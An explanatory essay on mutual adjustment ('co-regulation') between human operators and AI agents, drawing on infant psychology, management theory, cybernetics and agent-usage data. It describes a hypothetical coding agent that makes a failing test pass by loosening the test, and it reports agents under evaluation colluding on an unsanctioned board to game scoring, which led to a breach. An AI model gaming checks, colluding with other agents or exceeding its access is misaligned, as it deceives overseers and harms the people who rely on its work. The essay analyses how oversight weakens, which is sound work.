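# Co-regulation between human operators and AI systems: mutual adjustment and its limits

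## What does co-regulation between an operator and an AI system mean?

Co-regulation between a human operator and an AI system is ongoing interaction in which each changes its behaviour in response to changes in the other's. The operator is the person who directs and monitors the system while it works. The idea comes from psychologists who study infants and their mothers. Writers on AI have since adopted it, some as a proposal for keeping AI systems safe. If an operator and a system do co-regulate, nobody could predict their joint behaviour from the operator's instructions or the system's design alone.

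Suppose an engineer supervises a coding agent, an AI system that edits a program's files and runs commands, stopping for her approval before each action. On Monday she reads everything it proposes. She tells it to stop asking about formatting and, after it proposes edits of four hundred lines, to keep them short. She saves both instructions in a file that the agent reads at the start of every session. By Friday the edits are short and tidy, and she approves most of them unread. Her reliance (the extent to which she acts on its output without checking it) has grown because her corrections made the edits tidier. Then a test fails, and the agent makes it pass by loosening the test instead of repairing the program. She approves the edit, which is three lines long and looks like the forty before it.

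### Fogel's definition, and how much of it fits a machine

The developmental psychologist Alan Fogel defined co-regulation in his book *Developing Through Relationships* (1993) and repeats the wording in *A relational perspective on attachment*: each individual's action is "susceptible to being continuously modified by the continuously changing actions of the partner". He adds that the exchange must create information that neither partner could have had beforehand. On his account, two neighbours who exchange the same greeting every morning for years do not co-regulate, because the greeting creates no new information. The definitions in Bornstein and Esposito's *Coregulation* (2023) and Hopkins's university glossary entry *Co-regulation* (2019) do not require anything new to emerge.

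In live conversation, the listener nods, frowns or looks away while the speaker is still talking, so it is hard to decide who is sending. Fogel was arguing against describing communication as signal and response, in which two parties take turns sending and receiving.

Fogel (1992), in *Movement and communication in human infancy*, follows one such exchange through a series of photographs. A mother turns the head of her daughter Linda, about three months old, to get her attention. Linda looks at her briefly, then looks down and turns away, and the mother relaxes her grip on Linda's neck as she turns. How hard the mother presses seems to depend on how hard Linda is turning, but Fogel did not measure the pressure and called his reading speculative. His other data make a better argument. In an experiment with twenty infants at each of three ages, the infants looked at their mothers for 64% of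 the trial when lying flat and only 28% when sitting upright. A mother who wanted her baby to look at her, and who alone decided the baby's position, would lay it flat. Yet when Fogel and his colleagues filmed mothers week after week, letting them hold their babies as they liked, the pairs ended up with the baby upright and facing away. He infers that the babies helped decide the position. This is uncertain, since an older baby is also easier to hold upright, but it is the right kind of evidence for co-regulation because the pair settled on a position that one party, acting alone, would probably not have chosen.

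Mutual modification carries over to the coding agent, since the operator's messages alter its next edits and its edits alter what she chooses to read. The requirement of new information arguably carries over too, because she may not have known on Monday that she wanted short edits until she received a long one.

Fogel requires both partners to act at the same time in the fullest kind of co-regulation, which he calls symmetrical, but an operator and an AI system mostly take turns. A typical coding agent takes in a message, works, and returns a result, and if the engineer frowns at her screen while it works, the frown has no effect on it. This is much closer to the signal-and-response picture that Fogel rejected. Applying the term "co-regulation" to such a system therefore loosens its meaning from continuous adjustment to repeated adjustment.

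Another difference is that Hopkins includes feelings among the things that partners adjust, whereas the coding case works the same whether or not the agent has any. There is some precedent for non-human partners. Vedeler, in *Dialogue and Co-Regulation*, writes of infants' physical coregulation with things as well as persons, and *Entangled Bonds* applies the term to people and their dogs. A dog can return to a state of calm, however, and it is disputed whether an AI system has anything comparable or needs it to count as a partner.

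### Two other uses of the word

In the learning sciences, co-regulation usually means support from a more capable partner. A teacher or an able classmate helps a learner plan and check the work until the learner can do so alone. Fogel describes research on such guidance, in which a parent at first both asks and answers the questions in a game, and the child gradually takes over. The helper knows more throughout and intends the help to fade. Neither is true of the engineer and her agent, because she knows what the program is for, the agent may know the programming library better, and neither is expected to stop needing the other's help. Fogel also doubted that guidance ever ran in one direction. He thought that "the adult changes as much as the child", and that an adult who did not change would make a poor guide.

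In law, co-regulation is rule-making shared by government and industry. Cheong (2024), in *Collaborative Approaches to AI Governance*, treats it as a response to the failings of both top-down regulation and the free market, and studies how it has worked for online news and web comics in South Korea. This literature is about how officials, firms and professional bodies regulate an industry's conduct, so it has little to do with interactions between one operator and one machine. But Cheong's finding that shared responsibility can diffuse accountability is still relevant here. When the loosened test reaches customers, the engineer can say that the agent wrote it, and the agent's developer can say that the engineer approved it.

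### Supervisory control, one-way adaptation and feedback

The engineer's job is formally a case of supervisory control, in which a human sets goals, watches an automated system and intervenes, while the system does not shape how the human supervises. Someone who sets the temperature of a chemical reactor and watches the dials works this way. She responds to the dials, but supervisory control assumes that her training and her employer, not the reactor, determine what temperature she considers acceptable and how carefully she looks. That assumption fails in the coding case. The agent's tidy output changed how closely the engineer looked, even though the approval button and her job description stayed the same. An organisation can therefore set up supervisory control and get co-regulation without anyone having decided on it.

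Co-regulation also differs from one-way adaptation, as when a spam filter adjusts to a user who ignores it or a programmer learns the quirks of an old compiler. Infant researchers can distinguish the two by observation. For *Infant-Directed Speech From a Multidimensional Perspective*, a trained coder classified the interaction of mothers and infants second by second from video. Interaction was "symmetrical" when both partners were adjusting to each other and "unilateral" when one was trying to engage while the other stayed absorbed in something else. A second coder checked a quarter of the sessions and largely agreed, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.86 for symmetrical and 0.94 for unilateral interaction. A coding agent's log probably wouldn't allow such reliable classification, because a click on "approve" looks identical whether or not the engineer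 has considered the edit.

When adaptation runs both ways the result is a feedback loop, in which the effects of an action come back and alter the next one. To describe such a loop one needs a reference standard, the criterion of acceptable performance against which someone judges behaviour, and a gain, which is how strongly a party corrects for a given error. In the simplest model the error left after each correction is

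error after = (1 − gain) × error before.

If the engineer wants about four questions an hour and the agent asks twelve, the error is eight. With a gain of 0.5, the agent removes half the error each time she complains, so it goes from twelve questions to eight, then six, then five. With a gain of 1, it drops to four at once. With a gain of 1.25, it overshoots to two, which is too few for her. With a gain above 2, each correction makes the error larger.

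The equation treats the standard of four questions an hour as fixed and has no term for drift, the gradual movement of the standard or of behaviour away from the original requirement. For example, the engineer might get used to two questions an hour and come to find four irritating. The error would then disappear even though the agent hadn't changed.

### Within a task, across sessions, across model versions

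The two parties adjust over very different lengths of time, and by different means.

Within a task, over minutes or hours, the agent adjusts because the engineer's messages become part of the text that the underlying model processes before its next step. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, do not change. The engineer adjusts by shifting her attention to whatever has recently gone wrong. When the task ends, the agent's adjustments are lost unless someone has saved them.

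Over days and weeks of sessions, the agent's adjustments persist in the saved file, and the operator's persist as habits. The agent's are easier to undo, because she can open the file, find the line that forbids questions about formatting, and delete it. Her habit of approving test runs without reading them isn't written down anywhere, and she may not know she has it.

Over months, the developer replaces the model with a new version, perhaps trained partly on what users of the old one accepted and rejected. The engineer is one of a great many users, so she has almost no influence on the new version, but it affects her considerably because she brings to it habits she formed with the old one. The forty good edits that led her to trust the system came from a version she no longer uses. Any mutual adjustment here is between the developer and the whole population of users, so calling it co-regulation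 between the engineer and the model stretches the term considerably.

An hour-long experiment can detect adjustment within a task but will miss habits that take a month to form.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of co-regulation tend to conflate three claims: that operators and AI systems adjust to each other, that designers should aim for this, and that it can serve as oversight. A person could accept one of these claims and doubt another.

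Showing mutual adjustment requires evidence of influence in both directions, which correlation alone cannot provide. Bornstein and Esposito warn that measures of coregulation rest on associations, which often cannot reveal who is affecting whom. A mother and child also share genes, a home and a culture, which could explain an association between them. The engineer's approvals and the agent's tidiness might likewise both have risen because the week's tasks got easier. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) propose co-regulation in place of external control, and suggest measuring the coupling by the mutual information between human and AI decisions over repeated interaction. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one series reduces uncertainty about the other. Because it is the same in both directions, it cannot on its own distinguish a pair who adjust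 to each other from an operator who copies every suggestion.

An intervention is a better test of mutual influence. *Embodiment of intersubjective time* describes experiments in which infants and their mothers interacted through a television monitor until the experimenters replaced the live picture of the mother with a recording from the same session. Although the infants saw the same behaviour as before, they became angry and frustrated, probably because nothing they did affected it. A three-second delay in the live picture was enough to make infants lose interest. A comparable test for the coding agent would block one direction of influence at a time. Some engineers would work with an agent that ignored their corrections, to see whether their reliance still grew, and some agents would receive approvals from a fixed script, to see whether their edits still changed.

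If an engineer and an agent do adjust to each other, whether designers should encourage it depends on how many defects the pair lets through, how long the work takes, and how well the engineer copes when the agent is unavailable, compared with using an agent that does not adapt. The psychological literature gives no reason to assume that the adjustment helps. *From partner synchrony to corner support*, on competitive dancers and boxers, treats co-regulation as the structure of an exchange, with no guarantee of benefit. One dancer's alarm can spread until both partners are rigid, and a partner who stays calm instead of mirroring the alarm may do more good. *Entangled Bonds* makes a similar point about dogs and their owners, whose emotional alignment can prolong tension as easily as relieve it. An engineer and an agent who interrupt each other less every week are aligned, but their software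 may be getting better or worse.

The claim about oversight needs the most evidence. Oversight means monitoring a system against a standard, with the knowledge and power to correct or stop it. The overseer is the person charged with this, who may be the engineer or somebody else her firm appoints. To test the claim, we need to know how often unacceptable actions get caught. Average code quality is almost no guide to this, because such actions should be rare. An experimenter could plant faults like the loosened test in the agent's work, some in the first week of a collaboration and some in the tenth, count how many the engineer stops, and compare her results with those of an independent check, meaning a test or reviewer whose standard the interaction does not change. Speed, satisfaction and a falling number of disagreements would not support the claim, since the engineer and her agent were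 doing well on all three on the Friday when the loosened test went through.

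## Where does the idea of mutual adjustment at work come from?

In mutual adjustment, parties coordinate by responding directly and continually to each other, without a fixed plan or a superior's orders. Co-regulation consists of this process, which theorists described in factories and shops long before Fogel described it in infants. Some of these earlier theorists assumed that both parties have a stake in the result, some that both work at about the same speed, and some that each can be held accountable for its actions. Hardly anyone needed to state these assumptions when both parties were human.

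### Orders that come from the situation

Mary Parker Follett (1926), in *The Giving of Orders*, distinguishes two ways of receiving an order. In linear behaviour the worker accepts it "as passively as the woodshed accepts the wood", a phrase she borrowed from a reviewer. In circular behaviour the worker responds, and the response affects what the manager does next. Follett thought that managers met circular behaviour every day, whether or not they allowed for it. She also noticed that carrying out an order changes the situation it was meant for, so obeying an instruction can make it out of date.

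Follett's remedy was for both parties to study the problem together and do what it required, which she called obeying the law of the situation. In one of her examples, a customer complains about Sadie, a saleswoman in a store's cloak department. The head of the department could scold Sadie, or laugh it off to stay on good terms. Follett wanted them to work out how the store should handle such complaints, and then both abide by the answer. On this view, an order can also go from a subordinate to a superior. If her cook pointed out something that made her own instruction wrong, Follett would accept the correction. She still kept a place for authority. Employees should help plan an order before a manager gives it, but afterwards "the subordinate must obey".

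In a later paper, *The Process of Control* (1937), Follett applied the same thinking to whole firms. The University of Exeter's biographical entry, *FOLLETT, Mary Parker*, quotes the paper's first principle of coordination, "the reciprocal relating of all the factors in a situation". The other three principles are direct contact between the people responsible, starting early, and continuing the process throughout. She described what managers call central control as a gathering of many controls that already exist around the enterprise.

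In *Dynamic Administration*, her collected papers, Follett illustrates "reciprocal relating" with a shopkeeper who thought he was charging too much for a dollar pair of stockings and cut the price to 87 cents. Sales fell because customers decided that something must be wrong with the stockings. He had treated their opinion of the stockings as fixed, but it depended on the price. The engineer with the coding agent made a similar mistake if she treated her own attention as fixed while the edits got tidier.

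Follett assumes that the parties have a common stake. She writes that people owe obedience only to a "functional unity" to which they contribute. Without that unity, each side uses its knowledge of the other to handle them. Follett tells of a factory girl who had learned from a psychology course to be careful how she put things to managers if she wanted a favourable answer. Follett saw that employees would prepare their managers as actively as managers prepared them. The two sides would then be adjusting to each other without attending to the work.

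Follett also left unsolved the problem of how to supervise workers who resent being watched. In a Scottish legal case, an overman (a mine official) testified that he visited each working place twice a day, as the law required, but had never seen a certain man work. When the miners saw him coming, they stopped, sat down and waited for him to leave. At an engineering works on the Clyde, a blacksmith flew into a rage because the managing director had watched his fire for five minutes, and the shop stewards got a promise that it would not happen again. Follett concluded that supervision is necessary but that workers resent it, and she asked her audience how to reconcile the two. She rejected the suggestion that workers should elect their supervisors and offered no alternative. Although she was an early and sympathetic writer on mutual adjustment at work, she did not claim that it could replace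 checking.

### When work needs mutual adjustment

In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the American sociologist James D. Thompson argued that whether work requires this much contact depends on how jobs feed into each other. *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026) summarises his three types of interdependence. In pooled interdependence, people contribute separately to a common result, as when three engineers maintain three unrelated programs, and uniform rules are enough. In sequential interdependence, one person's output is the next person's input, as when a designer hands a specification to a programmer, and the firm needs a schedule. Reciprocal interdependence runs both ways and calls for mutual adjustment. The engineer and her coding agent are reciprocally interdependent, since its edits are her input and her corrections are its input.

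Thompson thought mutual adjustment used a lot of a firm's resources, and expected firms to limit it. In his propositions, as Nickols (2019) lists them in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*, organisations first try to place reciprocally dependent jobs next to each other in a small local group with some autonomy. They then deal with sequential dependence, and finally with pooled dependence. The people adjusting to each other in his account are colleagues who can easily reach one another, in a firm that polices how they use their discretion.

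Thompson expected firms to judge units by whether they keep the rules when rules coordinate the work, and by "the confidence expressed in them by coordinate units", meaning the colleagues they work with, when mutual adjustment coordinates it. Relying on that confidence is reasonable if the colleagues have looked closely at the work. By Friday the engineer had stopped doing so, so if the firm had asked her how well the agent was doing, her answer would have been reassuring but useless.

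Ju disputes that reciprocal work always needs coordination, using a criterion from distributed computing. A task is monotonic if new information never forces anyone to withdraw an earlier result. Several people can look for security flaws separately and pool their lists, because one person's finding does not cancel another's. But they cannot spend a shared budget separately, because each person's spending reduces what is left. On this account, reciprocal work needs coordination for correctness only when feedback retracts or restricts what someone has already produced.

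To illustrate the point, Ju gave ten tasks to teams of AI agents built on three models, with ten runs for each task and model. In half the conditions an orchestrating agent planned the work and reconciled conflicts, and in the other half the agents worked alone. Without coordination, the four tasks that divided a limited resource failed every time, while the other six succeeded in 60% to 100% of runs. The coordinated runs used 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens, the small units of text by which such systems measure their work. If a firm coordinates everything equally, the share of its spending that correctness did not require is

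avoidable share = (1 − f) × (c − 1) / c,

where f is the fraction of tasks that need coordination and c is how many times more a coordinated task costs. Ju judged that 17 of 65 standard business workflows needed it. With c at 2.3, the avoidable share is about 42%. This is an upper limit, and it depends on how one divides the work into parts: when Ju rechecked ten workflows under other reasonable assumptions, three changed category.

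The criterion helps show when the engineer and the coding agent need to coordinate. If the agent only adds explanatory notes to a program, the engineer can read them whenever she likes. If she sends an edit back, or the agent loosens a test the program previously had to pass, one of them has withdrawn an earlier result and they need to coordinate. But the experiment doesn't show that they should do so by mutual adjustment, because its coordinated teams had an orchestrator, whose role is closer to a boss's.

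The management scholar Henry Mintzberg distinguished five ways to coordinate work in *The Structuring of Organizations* (1979). In mutual adjustment, the people doing the work control it themselves by talking informally. In direct supervision, one person takes responsibility for the work of others, instructs them and monitors what they do. The other three each standardise one thing in advance, either the work process, the output or the workers' skills. In his example of a pottery studio, Ms Raku and her first assistant coordinate by talking, but as the studio grows she has to supervise, and later to standardise. Very complicated projects return to mutual adjustment because nobody knows enough beforehand to write the procedure.

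Mintzberg's mechanisms can operate at the same time, as several do in the coding case. The approval button is direct supervision, the saved file of instructions standardises the process, and the test suite standardises the output. Mutual adjustment also took place, and within a week it had weakened both the approval step and the test suite.

Standardising skills means trusting someone because of their training, as a hospital trusts a surgeon. Pakarinen and Huising, who study professional work, doubt that expertise is something a person carries around. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) explains that they see it as a product of relationships, and find evidence for this in radiology, policing, financial trading and law. If they are right, the engineer's ability to spot a bad edit depends partly on the colleagues she argues with about code. Banks builds a relational theory of human oversight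 on this idea, and makes the plausible forecast that AI systems will lead professionals to consult one another less. In this theory, professionals adapt AI systems to their work by curating data, monitoring models and translating outputs, but they develop expertise through relationships with other people, who can contest their judgement and who belong to professions with standards. Banks's account gives no reason to think that talking to the agent would develop expertise as well as talking to colleagues does.

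### What a regulator needs

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made far weaker assumptions about mutual adjustment. In the late 1940s he built the homeostat, a machine of four identical electrical units, each with a needle that had to stay near the middle of its range. Every unit sent current to the other three, so each needle's movement disturbed the rest. When a needle went outside its limits, a switch changed how that unit responded by stepping to another of 25 settings, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switching continued until all four needles stayed within their limits. If Ashby reversed one of the connections by hand, the units would start switching again until they reached another stable combination among the 390,625 (25⁴) possible.

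The units of Ashby's homeostat did not understand one another or share a purpose. To adjust to one another, each needed only a limit to stay within and a way to change its response when it went outside that limit. An AI system can easily meet these requirements, which supports the argument that coordination does not need symmetry between the parties. But the homeostat would settle into any arrangement that kept its needles within the limits Ashby had chosen. An engineer who rejects few edits and an agent that asks few questions have also reached a stable arrangement, though it may not be a good one.

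In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) Ashby asked how much a regulator can achieve at all. By variety he meant the number of distinguishable states that something can be in. His law of requisite variety puts a lower limit on how many different outcomes remain after regulation:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses.

Suppose a chemical reactor can drift to any whole number of degrees from four below its target to four above, which makes nine possible disturbances. An operator with nine suitable corrections can bring it back to target every time. If she can only heat by three degrees, cool by three degrees or do nothing, she can at best leave it one degree low, on target or one degree high. The number of outcomes, three, is the number of disturbances divided by the number of corrections, and no other set of three fixed corrections would leave fewer.

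*Cognitive Superiority* (Norlander, 2026), an article on military command, gives Ashby's law in its popular form, that a regulator must have at least as much variety as the system it regulates. This is too strong, because it holds only for perfect regulation, and Ashby's inequality also requires that no single response turn two different disturbances into the same outcome. Heating a reactor by three degrees meets this condition, because a reactor that started colder is still colder afterwards. Pressing a stop button violates it, because the result is that nothing happens, whatever the agent was about to do. One response can therefore deal with any number of dangers, provided that the operator knows when to use it and can accept losing the work.

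Knowing when to use each response is the harder part for the engineer. She can type whatever she likes to the agent, but she can tell apart only so many kinds of fault in the time she has. Co-regulation can help by reducing the variety she has to deal with, as it did when she got the agent to keep its edits short. She gains some control if the agent really does fewer kinds of thing, but loses some if its edits only look more alike, as she did with the loosened test.

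Norlander also cites Conant and Ashby's (1970) theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The engineer's model of her agent is mostly her memory of forty good edits, so it is a poor guide to a kind of edit that was not among them.

### Constraints that neither party sets

An obvious weakness of Follett's law of the situation is that people can disagree about what the situation requires. She admitted this and expected more disagreement under her method. Ecological psychology suggests a way for people to get more of the answer from the situation itself.

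The American psychologist James Gibson held that animals perceive their surroundings in terms of what they can do there, and he called these possibilities affordances. A ledge at knee height affords sitting to an adult but not to a small child, so the affordance depends on both the ledge and the sitter. Gibson's account of behaviour therefore starts from the fit between a creature and its environment, and it assumes that the creature has a body and needs. The term can be extended to a coding agent, though it loses some of its meaning. If the agent has permission to edit a test file, the file affords loosening the test as well as improving it, and the engineer who granted the permission may have intended only the improvement.

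Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente used ecological ideas to design displays for industrial plants. Designers cannot foresee every fault, so a display that leads the operator through set procedures is least useful in the emergencies that matter most. Rasmussen and Vicente proposed showing the constraints that govern the work instead. In a water tank, for example, the level must rise if more water flows in than out. A display that shows inflow, outflow and level together lets the operator notice when the three are inconsistent and suspect a leak or a broken sensor, even if no procedure mentions either.

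This approach is attractive for mutual adjustment because physical constraints, such as the conservation of mass, stay fixed. However much the operator and the automation adapt to each other, the tank will still overflow if too much goes in. Rasmussen and Vicente assume that designers can identify such constraints and that neither party can alter them. Both assumptions are fairly safe in a power station. In software, the closest equivalent is often a test, which somebody wrote and which the agent may be able to rewrite. Denying the agent permission to edit some tests would restore part of the protection that physical constraints give the plant operator, but those tests would catch only the faults their author thought of.

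### The pair as the unit of analysis

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied how the crew of a US Navy ship worked out its position. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he describes how some sailors sight landmarks and report the bearings by telephone, while one records the bearings and another draws them as lines on a chart. The ship's position is where the lines cross. No one on board performs the whole calculation, and part of it is done by laying a ruler on paper, so Hutchins treated the crew and their instruments together as a single thinking system.

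Edwin Hutchins was aboard when the ship lost power on its way into harbour and its gyrocompass failed. Each bearing now needed extra arithmetic. The crew members passed parts of the calculation back and forth, each responding to what the others had done or left undone, and eventually settled into a steady division of labour that nobody had designed. This is one of the clearest cases of mutual adjustment in the literature. Several conditions helped the crew adjust. Everyone would suffer if the ship ran aground, the sailors could overhear one another, and the senior ones had done the junior ones' jobs and could tell when a number sounded wrong.

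Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who study people operating complex technology, similarly treat an operator and a machine working together as one unit, which they call a joint cognitive system. They ask how well the pair keeps control of its task, rather than how good the person and the machine are separately. The boundary of the system depends on the question. Pilot and aircraft are one joint system when the question is how to land, but an analyst studying delays would include air traffic control. Davis (2026), in *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, goes further and proposes the interaction itself as the primary thing to study in creative work with AI, arguing that a finished drawing does not show how the two partners arrived at it.

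Treating the pair as a unit suits co-regulation well because it can reveal failures that testing either party alone would miss. The engineer might do well in an exam on code review, and the agent on a benchmark, even though together they shipped a broken program. Treating them as a unit is less useful for deciding what to do next. To prevent a repeat, her firm has to find out whether she read the edit and why the agent made it, which means examining each of them separately. The firm also has to decide who is responsible for the failure, and a joint cognitive system cannot be held responsible. The same tension appears in Norlander's article, where humans and machines are "co-equal capability components" of the joint system but only humans command.

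### Partners who stay autonomous

Enactive theory, which grew out of biology, treats thinking as something an organism does by interacting with its surroundings. In 2007 Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo extended it to social life as participatory sense-making. In their example, two people meet in a narrow corridor, step aside in the same direction, correct themselves, and block each other again. For a few seconds the interaction sustains itself even though both want to pass, and each person's movements make sense only as a response to the other's. The engineer's habit of approving edits unread may be similar, in that neither she nor anyone at her firm chose it.

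De Jaegher and Di Paolo add the condition that an encounter counts as social interaction only if both participants remain autonomous, although the encounter may expand or reduce what each can do. If one person pushed the other along the corridor, they would not be interacting in this sense. This condition makes participatory sense-making more demanding than Ashby's account, but how demanding depends on what "autonomous" means.

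*Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence* (De Loor, Manac'h and Tisseau, 2009) uses a minimal cell to illustrate the enactive idea of keeping oneself in existence. The cell has a membrane with a catalyst inside. Raw material passes in through the membrane, and the catalyst turns it into parts that repair any holes. The cell lasts because the membrane holds in the catalyst needed to repair it. On this theory, things in the cell's surroundings have meaning for it because they help or threaten its survival.

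A coding agent does not repair itself by editing programs, and its survival does not depend on passing the tests. By the enactive standard, it looks more like the person being pushed. De Loor and colleagues see no obstacle to an artificial system having processes that regenerate one another in the required way, but they regard first-hand experience in machines as "without a doubt inaccessible, if not absurd", so they use enaction as a metaphor for AI. They suggest bringing a human into the loop so that any meaning the machine develops is relevant to somebody. They also criticize designers for concentrating on the artificial agent and neglecting how its environment changes along with it. They compare this change to a path worn by people walking, which is hard to undo.

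Engineers have built systems on these ideas. Davis and Rafner (2025), in *AI Drawing Partner*, describe an agent that shares a canvas with a human artist. Because the artist can draw while the agent is drawing, the system comes closer than a typical coding agent to the simultaneous adjustment Fogel had in mind. The agent learns what the artist likes from her lines and her votes on its contributions, but it does not track her gaze or expression. One expert artist completed five abstract and five representational sessions, and the software's record of the interaction differed significantly between the two kinds. This is useful evidence that one can measure how a collaboration unfolds. It doesn't indicate whether the agent was autonomous, since a drawing program with no stake in anything could have produced the same difference.

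Follett would have objected to the condition. She called "co-ordinate autonomies" an impossible expression, because coordinating things means building them into a whole, and the whole changes its parts. She was criticizing the guild socialists, who wanted a congress to keep the balance between self-governing industries, so she didn't mean "autonomy" in the biologist's sense. The disagreement still matters if an operator is supposed to oversee an AI system. If Follett is right, the better an engineer and her AI agent work together, the less the engineer can judge its work from outside. De Jaegher and Di Paolo's account allows the engineer more independence, but even on their account she could lose much of her autonomy without losing all of it.

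### Which assumptions an AI system puts in doubt

Shared stakes are the most doubtful. If the loosened test ruins a customer's data, the engineer may lose her job, while the agent loses nothing that anyone has identified. Developers can train a system to act as though it cared about the outcome, but training rewards what they manage to measure. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, around 1,200 AI agents under evaluation coordinated through an unsanctioned message board to game their scoring. Their effort led to a breach of systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were evidently able to adjust to one another, but they lacked a common purpose with the people running the evaluation, and in Follett's theory that purpose is what makes coordination worth having.

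The condition of comparable speed fails for a simpler reason, which is that an agent can produce work faster than a person can review it. Sadie and her department head could talk a complaint through in the time it took to serve a customer. Suppose an agent produces an edit every minute and the engineer needs five minutes to read one properly. After an hour she has read 12 and 48 are waiting, and a faster model would make the backlog longer. She can make the agent wait, check a sample or approve the rest unread, but whichever she chooses, most of the adjusting now happens without her.

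Accountability is also in doubt, although the theories already differed on it. The Exeter entry describes a lecture in which Follett called final responsibility an illusion, because by the time an issue reaches the executives, others in the firm have already made the decision. The engineer is in much the same position when an edit arrives for approval, since the agent has already chosen how to deal with the failing test. But Follett held that responsibility accumulates from everyone who contributed, and she thought whoever gave a mistaken order should put it right. An agent can repair its edit if asked, but it cannot lose its reputation among colleagues or refuse to work that way again, and the developer who could change its behaviour takes no part in the conversation.

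Whether the agent counts as autonomous depends on the theory. It meets Ashby's modest requirements but not the enactive requirement, at least as De Loor and colleagues describe it.

These writers also assume, without dwelling on it, that colleagues know how to find out who holds a piece of information, whose permission they need, and what has changed since yesterday. Barres and colleagues give the example of working out employees' service dates after a merger. The arithmetic is easy once somebody has reconciled a handbook, a merger agreement and the recollections of former staff. They examined 522 prominent AI benchmarks and found that only 118, or 23%, claimed to cover any such organisational difficulty. Work with colleagues was nearly absent from the benchmarks, so AI systems may be better or worse at it than anyone has shown.

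An AI system removes one of Follett's difficulties. Her miners put down their tools when the overman appeared, but being watched doesn't obviously stop a coding agent from working. The agent's log can record every command it runs, though somebody still has to read it.

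## How do operators adjust to the systems they run?

People who steer a machine by hand adjust how strongly they react to its errors, and engineers have measured this precisely since the 1960s. People who run AI agents mostly adjust how much they check, which researchers have only begun to measure. Both adjustments are usually sensible responses to the machine's past behavior, but they can leave an operator badly prepared for a kind of failure she hasn't seen.

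### Steering and the crossover model

The American engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues studied pilots using a stick to keep a marker centred on a display as it wandered unpredictably. They varied how the stick controlled the marker. In the easier versions, the stick's position set the marker's position or speed. In the hardest version, it set the marker's acceleration, so the marker kept moving after the pilot centred the stick.

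The pilots changed their behaviour to suit. When the stick set the marker's speed, they moved it roughly in proportion to the error. When it set the acceleration, they also reacted to how fast the error was growing, which amounts to anticipating where the marker would go. When it set the position, they applied each correction more gradually. These changes offset the differences between the machines, so that pilot and machine together behaved in much the same way every time. McRuer's crossover model describes that combined behaviour:

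Yp(jω) × Yc(jω) ≈ ωc × e^(−jωτ) / (jω).

Here Yp is the pilot's response and Yc is the machine's. The error wobbles at a frequency ω, in radians per second (a full cycle is 2π radians). The delay τ is the pilot's reaction time, and j is the square root of −1, used to keep track of timing. The crossover frequency ωc measures how aggressively the pair corrects errors. Together they can remove most of a wobble much slower than ωc but can do little about a much faster one. The formula holds for frequencies near ωc.

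The right-hand side is an integrator with a delay. An integrator adds up its input over time, so the formula means that the pair shrinks the error at a speed proportional to the error a moment ago:

speed of correction = ωc × error τ seconds ago.

The crossover frequency therefore plays the same role as the gain in the example of the engineer who complains about her agent's questions, except that time is now continuous and the correction is delayed.

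Because the correction is late, the pilot can't correct as aggressively as she likes. An integrator's output lags behind a steady wobble by a quarter of a cycle, or π/2 radians, and the pilot's delay adds another ω × τ radians. If the total lag reaches half a cycle, or π radians, each correction arrives when the error has already reversed, and pushes the marker further out. At the crossover frequency the corrections are as large as the errors, so a wobble there would keep itself going. For the pair to be stable, the lag at that frequency must be less than half a cycle:

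π/2 + ωc × τ < π, which gives ωc < π / (2τ).

With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the limit is 3.14 / 0.6, or about 5.2 radians per second. A wobble at that frequency takes 1.2 seconds per cycle, so the pilot's delay is a quarter of a cycle, which is the lag that causes trouble. If tiredness or a slow display raised the delay to 0.5 seconds, the limit would fall to about 3.1 radians per second.

Suppose a pilot is working comfortably at a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second when her aircraft becomes twice as responsive to the stick. If she keeps moving the stick as before, the crossover frequency doubles to 6 and the aircraft starts to oscillate. To prevent this, she has to halve her response. When experimenters altered the machine's sensitivity, McRuer's pilots adjusted theirs in the opposite direction, and the crossover frequency hardly moved. Their task would have been harder if the machine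 had been adjusting to them at the same time.

The model describes practised people doing one continuous task and has no term for a pilot who stops watching, so it doesn't apply directly to an engineer who clicks "approve" once a minute. But it does give a reason not to judge a human and a machine only by their combined results. The pilots' changes cancelled out the machine's, so someone who recorded only those results would have missed most of what the pilots were doing. Similarly, a firm could see steady software quality while its AI agent improved and its engineer's checking got worse.

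### Approving more and interrupting more

An operator can rely more on a coding agent by skimming its proposals, or by changing the settings so that it no longer asks for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best available figures on the settings, from users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

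Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. More experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to ask for approval. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck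 or doing too much. Claude, the model behind the agent, categorized these reasons.

The rise in auto-approval has several other possible explanations. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some of the rise is probably people discovering a setting they would have wanted on the first day. The agent may also deserve more trust than it used to. Among Anthropic's own staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The auto-approval figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so users who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

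The interruption figures are even harder to interpret. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would require more intervention from anyone. Interruptions per turn can also rise while interruptions per action fall. Suppose a new user's turn contains five actions, because she approves each one, and an experienced user's turn contains twenty. If the new user interrupts 5% of her turns, she interrupts once per hundred actions. If the experienced user interrupts 9% of his, he interrupts less than half as often per action.

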